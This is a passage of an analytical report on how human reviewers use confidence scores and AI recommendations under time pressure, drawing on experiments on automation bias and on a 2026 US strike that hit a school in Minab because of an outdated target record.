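In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people can respond sensibly to a confidence score without making better decisions. They asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker guessed, then received information about the AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. The workers' own guesses were right 65% of the time, and the AI's were right 75% of the time.

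Some workers saw a statement of how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. They adopted its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who did not see the statement adopted its answers at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low. Showing this confidence statement matched workers' trust to the AI's confidence, but their final answers were no more accurate.

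There were two reasons. People mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident, so there were few disagreements that the score could help resolve. The cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people, and their guesses were no better than the AI's.

Suppose a system examines 200 images and gives half of them high confidence scores. It is right on 96 of the high-scoring images and 60 of the low-scoring ones, while a reviewer is right on 86 and 54. Without the scores, the reviewer sides with the system half the time, at random, and gets 148 images right on average. With the scores, the reviewer follows the system on the high-scoring images, uses personal judgement on the others, and gets 150 right.

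Now suppose the reviewer also has a radar feed that the system lacks, and so gets 76 of the low-scoring images right instead of 54.

| Correct answers out of 200 | Reviewer has only the images | Reviewer also has radar |
|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden | 148 | 159 |
| Scores shown and followed | 150 | 172 |
| System alone | 156 | 156 |

The reviewer uses the scores in the same way in both columns. They add two correct answers in the first and 13 in the second, because only the reviewer with radar does better than the system on the doubtful images. Compared with accepting every answer from the system, the change in accuracy is:

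share of images with low scores × (reviewer's accuracy on them − system's accuracy on them)

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a real task that resembles the second column. People and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, as the formula predicts. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

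They then tried ten ways of helping the raters with the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

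In this arrangement, the confidence score determines which items go to a person, who doesn't need to see the score. A targeting cell could do the same by sending an analyst the image and radar track for each low-confidence detection, but not the system's label. It would first have to measure whether its analysts do better than the system on those detections.

### When a display changes what people count as cautious

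Soldiers making very fast decisions may rely on a display most when it is least accurate. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to identify it as friend or enemy by its camouflage while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

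In one round, the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy and updated ten times a second. The soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average. Neither display had a clear effect on the overall error rate.

The displays did change how the soldiers treated distant figures in clear, unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, calls of "enemy" were wrong 18% of the time and calls of "friendly" 38%. The soldiers seem to have called a figure an enemy only when they were fairly sure, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%, so this caution had almost disappeared.

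The sample is small, and the plausible ranges around the 18% and the 33% overlap. The paper's equivalent number for the bar lies outside its own stated range, so it is not usable. At close range, the soldiers stayed cautious with every display. The simulated threat estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers gave it more weight at long range, where it was less accurate.

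Air-defence operators responded differently. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro et al., 2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators had a few minutes to identify objects from uncertain sensor data. For one group, line thickness showed how accurate the sensor values were, translucent circles showed where the object might be, and a number from 0 to 1 rated the track.

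Operators with this display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They also gave objects higher priority and labelled more of them hostile or suspect. They were no more accurate, no slower and no more confident than the other group. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty. The experiment had so few operators that it could easily have missed a moderate rise in false alarms. Even a small rise would matter in a sky as full of friendly aircraft as the one over Iraq in 2003.

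People choosing a helicopter landing site avoided areas where the slope was uncertain. Korporaal and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, asked 34 people to pick one of six marked sites for a mountain rescue. Half had 25 seconds per map. On some maps, dots marked areas where the slope might be steeper or gentler than it looked.

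About 89% of choices were correct, and neither the dots nor the time limit measurably affected accuracy. But when two sites were both acceptable, the dots multiplied the odds of choosing the flatter, more distant one by 3.9. That could be sensible, since a doubtful slope might turn out to be too steep, but it also means a longer wait for the injured person. The time limit did not make people report more stress, so the result may not hold for reviewers in real danger. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of decisions in the timed group that ran out of time.

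In all three experiments, people seem to have relied on both the display and a habit or assumption about which mistake is worse. If the display shows only "uncertain", they have to choose that assumption themselves, unless a commander sets it with an instruction such as "below 95%, hold fire and ask for a second sensor". The instruction needs to suit the case, because holding fire is not the cautious choice when the object may be a missile heading for the ship.

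### Colours, labels and hidden text

Small design choices can mislead people when the system is wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and marked each with either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

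For one of these emails, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. Of the people who saw numbers, 96% chose the right reply, compared with 84% of those who saw colours. The red light probably steered some of them away from the correct answer. For the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. The colour group was right 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the number group, perhaps because two matching lights made people read the replies themselves.

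Two emails are too few to say which format is better, and the difficulty of each email may also have affected the results. They do show how much can depend on where the designer puts the boundary between colours. If green starts at 80%, scores of 79% and 81% will look very different, while 81% and 99% will look the same.

Users may not read information that they have to uncover. In *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control*, Rocca, Ayanwale and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of showing the probability of a target's identity on a tactical map. One was a permanent label, and the other was a dot that revealed the text when the user hovered over it. The software paused a simulated battle at decision points to test what users had understood, and users with the permanent labels understood more.

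The sample was small, and the test measured awareness rather than the quality of decisions. The work comes from West Point's *2025 GEN Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference*, a conference for undergraduate projects. The explanation is still plausible, because people can't take a number into account if they haven't seen it.

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), an Australian defence review, reports that people were worse at identifying targets when written confidence was added to a symbol than when they saw the symbol alone. The 2025 test made a different comparison, between visible and hidden text, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Both fit the rule of showing the uncertainty once, where the reviewer is already looking. The review also found that static displays generally worked better than animated ones, and that people don't always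 perform best with the display they prefer.

Uncertainty about a location should be shown on the map. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 US submarine officers to decide when they knew another vessel's position well enough to fire a torpedo. The decisions took about ten minutes. The officers hit the target about 80% of the time when they saw the possible positions drawn on the screen, and 62% when they saw them listed in a table.

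The drawing helped only the officers who did not teach this skill, and with it they did almost as well as the experts. The drawing also contained somewhat more information than the table. The percentages are approximate because the paper reports 37 hits and misses, although 15 officers with two scenarios each would produce 30.

### Doubt in a written answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. One score for the whole answer hides this, so designers have tried to mark the doubtful parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. Participants could also search the web.

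One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading behind doubtful words. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

- Shading made people agree with the model more often. One possible reason is that the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them.
- The single bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but no more likely to agree with the model.
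- The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. They seem to have treated the model's account of its own doubts as a substitute for checking.

The displays used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the estimates' quality. The drop in outside checking would still worry headquarters staff, because marking the weak points in an intelligence summary could make an analyst less likely to open the original intercept.

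Cautious wording has a similar problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate. People had become more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike. Villavicencio and colleagues say the exact words can matter too, citing a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

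### Displays for seconds, minutes and hours

A reviewer with only seconds to decide can use one fixed symbol and a rule learned beforehand. The symbol could have three states, such as "above the action threshold", "below it" and "outside tested conditions". The last state should also remove the label, since the soldiers in virtual reality relied on threat estimates for figures they could not see clearly. This design follows from the lack of any accuracy gain in the 3.3-second task and the review's findings on clutter and animation, but no experiment described here has tested it. Practice may help with speed, but *Practice with uncertainty integration improves performance on a qualitatively different task* found that it did not make people more accurate in a new task.

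When a reviewer has minutes to decide, the order of the information matters more than its format. The reviewer can look at the image and any independent evidence first, record an answer, and only then see the system's label with its probability and the likeliest alternative. This protects the reviewer's own judgement and creates a record of when the reviewer and the system disagree. It takes longer, so it suits a 30-minute or five-minute check better than a one-minute one. The screen should also let the reviewer ask for more evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used such an option in a fact-checking experiment with a five-minute limit, and asked people who chose it whether they thought the AI was wrong or just needed more information.

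When the reviewer has hours to decide, one overall score is not enough. For a planned strike on a building, the reviewer needs separate estimates for what the building is, who uses it now and how many people are inside, with the date and source of each. The map should show the possible blast area and any doubt about the location. The reviewer should also be required to consult at least one source outside the system, because detailed uncertainty displays can discourage people from doing so. The experiments above involved decisions made in seconds or minutes, so this advice is based more on reasoning than on direct tests.

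### How a failing display shows itself

Evaluators can judge whether a display works from reviewers' decisions if the software records the score it showed, the reviewer's answers before and after seeing the score, the time taken and the sources opened. They cannot judge this by asking reviewers whether they like the display.

| What the records show | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
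| Reviewers accept items scored 60% as often as items scored 99% | They do not notice or understand the display | Move it next to the target, or use a simpler format |
| Acceptance follows the scores, but final decisions are no better than the system's own | Reviewers find the same cases hard as the system does | Give them another sensor or source, not another display |
| Calls of "hostile" rise or fall after a new display arrives, though the traffic is the same | The display has changed what reviewers count as caution | State what to do with doubtful cases |
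| Decisions change sharply between 79% and 81% | A colour boundary is driving them | Add steps, or show the number |
| Reviewers open fewer images and outside sources than before | They treat the display as a check in itself | Show the score only after they have looked at the evidence |
| Reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones after seeing a high score | The score is too high, or they give it too much weight | Hide it until someone has tested it again |

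## How reviewers behave under time pressure

People under time pressure examine less evidence and rely more on habit, first impressions or the machine's advice. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how reliable those shortcuts are. For example, relying more on the machine can improve a reviewer's results if its advice is nearly always right, but lets more of its mistakes through if the system is poor.

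### What people stop checking

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of a picture people looked at before they decided. It asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and people uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. One group had five seconds per bag and the other ten.

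People given five seconds to search a picture of a bag for weapons were right 83.7% of the time, and those given ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. When a bag held no weapon, the five-second group uncovered less of the picture before calling the bag safe. When a bag held a weapon, they searched about as much of the picture as the ten-second group, but faster.

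Hurry also made people depend on their expectations. In 70% of the bags with a weapon, the weapon was in the same quarter of the picture. People with ten seconds found weapons equally well in every quarter, but people with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was in one of the other three. An analyst who found the last six launchers under trees might likewise spend a short review looking only at trees.

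For half of the bags, people first saw the verdict of software that was right 85% of the time. They were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and they stopped searching empty bags sooner. Time pressure did not make them rely on the software more, and they had little reason to, since they were already more accurate than it was.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against a recommendation, from strong automation bias, in which they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. As an example of people overriding what their instruments showed, they cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25%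 of those who used a traditional checklist. More time helps reviewers who haven't looked at the evidence, but it may do little for those who have looked and still trust the machine more.

Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors as automation bias when operators have an unreasonable workload. They argue that if Israeli analysts really had only seconds to review each name on Lavender's lists, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system. An investigator who accepts this argument would first examine the role of whoever set the pace of review.

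### When hurry makes people follow the machine

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied time pressure directly. They gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out, though they could still answer late.

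| | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Matched wrong or second-best advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice shown at the start | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

The accuracy score gives half credit for choosing the second-best medicine. When people could see the advice, timers nearly halved the time they took and lowered their accuracy by only three points. But they gave the same answer as bad advice much more often, which the small drop in accuracy doesn't show. Some of them may have reached that answer themselves, since people without an AI also made more mistakes under timers.

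Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 people moved towards an AI's estimate in a pathology task, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues simulated the work of a planner who matches missiles to missions. As time ran short, planners used the automation more often, but their strategies did not change significantly.

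Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, people said whether they belonged to the same person, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. Part of this difference arose because first answers were less accurate when people had less time, so the system disagreed with them more often.

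The system was right 92.3% of the time, and people who used it were right 78% to 80% of the time at every speed. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors they accepted, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. On the pairs the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut accuracy by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten.

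Time pressure can even improve performance when a system is very reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more and did as well as or better than it did alone.

Whether deferring to the system under time pressure makes a reviewer more accurate depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree. If time pressure makes a reviewer defer in ten more disagreements and the system is right in seven, the reviewer gains seven correct answers and loses three. If the system is right in only four, the reviewer gains four and loses six. A system can be accurate overall and still be wrong in most disagreements, because most of its correct answers may be on easy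 cases where nobody disagrees. A hurried reviewer could use a confidence score to judge when deferring is safe, if the score were reliable in those disagreements.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about future officers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

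Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random: whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

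| | Cadets | Civilians | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The first row shows 20 errors by cadets in 516 rounds and 143 by civilians in 1,592. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so this error was impossible in them. The second row excludes the rounds with right advice, which roughly doubles the rates, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The second row is therefore the better measure of how often a reviewer lets a wrong recommendation through.

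The third row counts 229 cases of "aversion", in which cadets kept their first answer after receiving correct advice. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, that is 89% of them. In many of these cases, the cadets must have already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

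In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test rounds were as accurate as in practice, about 59 of the cadets' 258 answers were wrong. Cadets corrected 29 of these, so they rejected correct advice about half the time they needed it. Civilians would have rejected it about 80% of the time. Both estimates are rough and probably too low, because the test rounds were harder than practice. Still, cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

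The civilians' 52% is close to what guessing between two answers would give. Many of them had little basis for resisting an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores partly accounts for this, and the cadets still did better after the adjustment.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and knowledge of AI may explain the gap, but they did not vary either one. In their analysis, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy. They took the test three years after the civilians, who answered in 2022, and people's experience of AI had changed in between.

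Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and 4.6% when they did not. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The paper's summary table gives the cadets' overall rate as 14%, about twice what these figures imply, so the ratio between the two rates is more useful than the rates themselves.

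But the description was not a confidence score, and it contained no information in this experiment because the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Participants got no feedback in the test rounds that could have revealed this. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim of testing, and they would presumably respond to a false claim too.

Whether rejecting advice was a mistake depends on how often the advice is right. A cadet who is right 77% of the time alone would do worse by always following this adviser, which was right half the time. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same cadet would make 18 more errors in every 100 decisions by ignoring it than by always following it.

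The comparison suggests that cadets with only seconds to look are less likely than young civilians to abandon a correct answer because a machine gave a different one. It doesn't measure the effect of time pressure, because every participant worked under it.

### The nine-country study

The civilians came from a larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whom Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had tested on the same task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Because the two studies share data, the second does not independently confirm the first.

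Horowitz and Kahn studied how experience with AI affects people's willingness to take its advice. People with the least AI background switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

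Half the advice was right and switching to it was often a good decision, so switching is not the same as automation bias. A more informative figure in the paper's appendix shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Few people were at the top of the AI background scale, though, since only 25 correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

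Less skilled participants also switched their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Switching was also about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but these rounds had both a shorter time limit and aircraft with a hidden wing or tail, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to time pressure.

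A short introductory course on AI could therefore make staff more willing to follow a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Training in the task itself, such as telling a launcher from a fuel truck, lets them reach their own answer and defend it when the system disagrees.

### Thirty seconds to decide and a late result

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a chain of decisions in a naval battle game, whereas each decision in the experiments so far stood alone. The 26 participants, who played as commanders, were video-game players rather than officers. Each had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player had 30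 seconds to decide while the battle continued. A game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a final score.

The timing of the defence had the largest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same defence, although the timing of the attack affected the score less. Players also tended to be more cautious after heavy losses.

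Parakh and Feigh inferred this from the players' moves and did not analyse the reasons the players gave. Their "best" strategy is the one that scored highest in these games. All players had the same 30 seconds, so the misplaced corrections may be due to the late feedback rather than to time pressure. Half the players saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh report no effect of the score.

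A headquarters may not learn that a strike was wrong until days later, and a detection model, a database, an analyst and a commander may all have contributed to it. Staff who learn only that the strike was wrong may retrain the detection model when the fault was an outdated database entry. To find the fault, they need a record of what each step contributed.

### Five remedies and their cost in time

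The table uses the earlier example of a headquarters whose ten reviewers complete 240 half-hour checks a day. Only the figure for the added burden of answering first comes from an experiment.

| Remedy | Cost in time | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the system's known errors | At an hour a week each, 20 of 1,680 weekly checks | Indirect, from a hiring task |
| Answering before seeing the advice | 14 seconds per decision under timers | Experiments, with mixed effects on accuracy |
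| A prompt that demands a reason | At 20 seconds, a third of a one-minute review or 1% of a half-hour check | Argument only |
| Rotation and breaks | At ten minutes an hour, 40 checks a day | Accuracy falls with time on task in face matching |
| Protection for those who refuse | None for the reviewer, but a second opinion delays the strike | Argument only |

Specific warnings about errors seem to work better than appeals to responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, told one group that the system made errors and another that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, the warned group clicked on detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 14.5 for the responsible group and 12.5 for a control group. The groups had only about 30 people each, and individuals varied widely. For targeting staff, the equivalent would be weekly practice on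 past mistakes, such as drilling rigs that the detector labelled as launchers, with the answer given straight after each case.

In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the advice matched bad advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw it at the start. They were not significantly more accurate, and they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Over a 12-hour shift, that would mean about 785 decisions instead of 1,050. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a clearer benefit with luggage X-rays. Cutting the viewing time from 9 to 4.5 seconds made people less accurate when the advice came first, but not when it came after their own inspection. Still, people and software together mostly did worse than the software alone.

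Answering before seeing the system's answer is not enough if the reviewer can't look at the image again. Hua and colleagues' participants also answered first, but the faces were no longer on screen when the system disagreed. Those who had only guessed switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who felt certain switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. Participants relied on how unsure they were of their own answer because they had nothing else to judge by. A targeting screen should keep the image in view, and reviewers should get more time when the system disagrees with them.

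Slowing every reviewer down equally wastes some of their time. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would follow bad advice in the second half, though personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them. On hard puzzles under timers, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among the half of participants most prone to follow bad advice. The other half gained little and took longer. This analysis was exploratory, but a headquarters could try requiring reviewers with a record of following bad advice to answer difficult cases before seeing the AI's recommendation.

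Jovchevski and colleagues propose prompts that make users reflect on a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the recommendation. They expect both to reduce automation bias. The prompts should apply to approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require a written reason, approving is quicker, which gives hurried reviewers another incentive to approve. A useful prompt asks a question the reviewer can answer only by looking at the evidence, such as the date of the latest image, because a box marked "reviewed" can be ticked without looking.

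One reason to rotate reviewers is that people, unlike computers, get worse at matching faces the longer they work, as Hua and colleagues note. How tired people use advice is less clear. Reichenbach (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, remarked that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the operator's condition. A new reviewer also has to learn what the last one knew about the area, so rotation suits streams of separate images better than a single building that one analyst has followed for weeks.

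Reviewers whose commander counts approvals risk their careers when they disagree with a machine. Participants in these experiments did not face that risk, and no screen design will remove it. A commander can protect reviewers who refuse by no longer using approvals to measure performance, letting a refusal stand until a second person has seen the evidence, and treating an honest refusal that turns out to be wrong as information about the system. Some targets will be lost as a result, and more will be lost if reviewers refuse out of general distrust. Records of how often refusals were right would show whether that is happening.

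### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system can lose the ability to do the work without it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this as a well-recognised long-term effect of automation bias. The experiments above lasted about an hour or less, which is too short to show this effect. Patriot officers lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, but an Army briefing attributed this to their training.

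Careful habits can fade much faster than skill. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes. People who began without timers worked slowly at first, but after one timed block they stayed fast even when the timers were gone. Practice at the puzzles probably explains some of this, but Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to work quickly and keep doing so even if it makes them less accurate. After a week of heavy fighting, a targeting cell may therefore keep skimming when the pace drops, unless a supervisor checks how long reviews take and which sources people open.

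Reviewers' own skill matters most when the system fails at a busy moment. Timers cut the accuracy of people without an AI by 15 percentage points, five times the drop among people who had one. Reviewers therefore need to practise without the system's labels, and sometimes with a time limit. If the headquarters set aside one check in 20 for this, reviewers would do 12 checks a day unaided.

Senior staff need the practice too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem when the automation gave no alert.

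## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and US target data still listed it as part of the base. People in the US military had information before the strike that cast doubt on the target. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the building was no longer part of the base, and the target databases carried warnings that entries on Iran were out of date.

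The missiles seem to have gone where planners sent them. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to people briefed on a preliminary military investigation. The planners were wrong about what the building was, so more accurate missiles would not have helped.

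### The death toll

The most reliable count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians. Airwars spent months identifying victims by name and has confirmed 157, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026). They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. Airwars estimates that between 157 and 168 people died in total. After bombs began falling on Tehran, teachers had phoned parents to collect their children, and five of the dead were parents.

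A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian figures are higher and vary. AP says state media reported 168 deaths in all, but Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a toll of at least 175.

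### A school in an old record

The change to the building was visible in satellite images. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of CNN's reporting, describes images from 2013, 2016 and 2025. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, mentions one from 2018.

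| Date | What someone could see or had recorded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound | US data list the site as military |
| 2016 | A fence separates the two, and the school has its own entrance | The US entry stays the same |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | The US entry stays the same |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in an intelligence tool | The tool has no link to the target database |
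| December 2025 | Many people playing in the school yard | The site remains a target |
| Before the strike | Database warnings call for old entries to be updated | Senior commanders reportedly bypass them |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains why the 2019 note didn't change the target list. The military's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so a correct observation in one of them doesn't change the target list unless someone copies it across.

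A US official told AP that staff had not passed on the analyst's discovery widely enough, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the entry.

The Decoder also reports, citing the New York Times, that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, the image dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the playground. In that case, reviewers must have either failed to look at it closely or trusted the label more than the picture.

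### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that both MIDB and MARS had flagged information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. The alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

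According to Yuan's summary, Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war. The analysts did not have time to update every entry, so they started with the mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the attack began, some by ten years.

Updating the entries for the most dangerous targets first was defensible. But a naval base would still have been there the next day, so commanders could have postponed the strike until someone had checked the entry. They seem to have assumed that they could strike without updating the entry because the update was a low priority.

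The ordinary process also offered chances to catch the mistake. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people usually review fixed targets chosen in advance again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The Decoder mentions another optional step, target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is not known whether Central Command carried it out.

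### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

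A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The timeline supports only part of that claim. The cuts did not cause the error in the target entry, which had been wrong for years before Hegseth took office, and Bryant said staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. But the cuts did remove people who might have found the error. A specialist whose job was to ask who used the building would at least have had a reason to look beyond the military label.

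### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

The first accounts attributed the strike to human error. The officials in the New York Times report thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the staff who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school through an internet search. Reuters had found the school by searching Iranian business listings.

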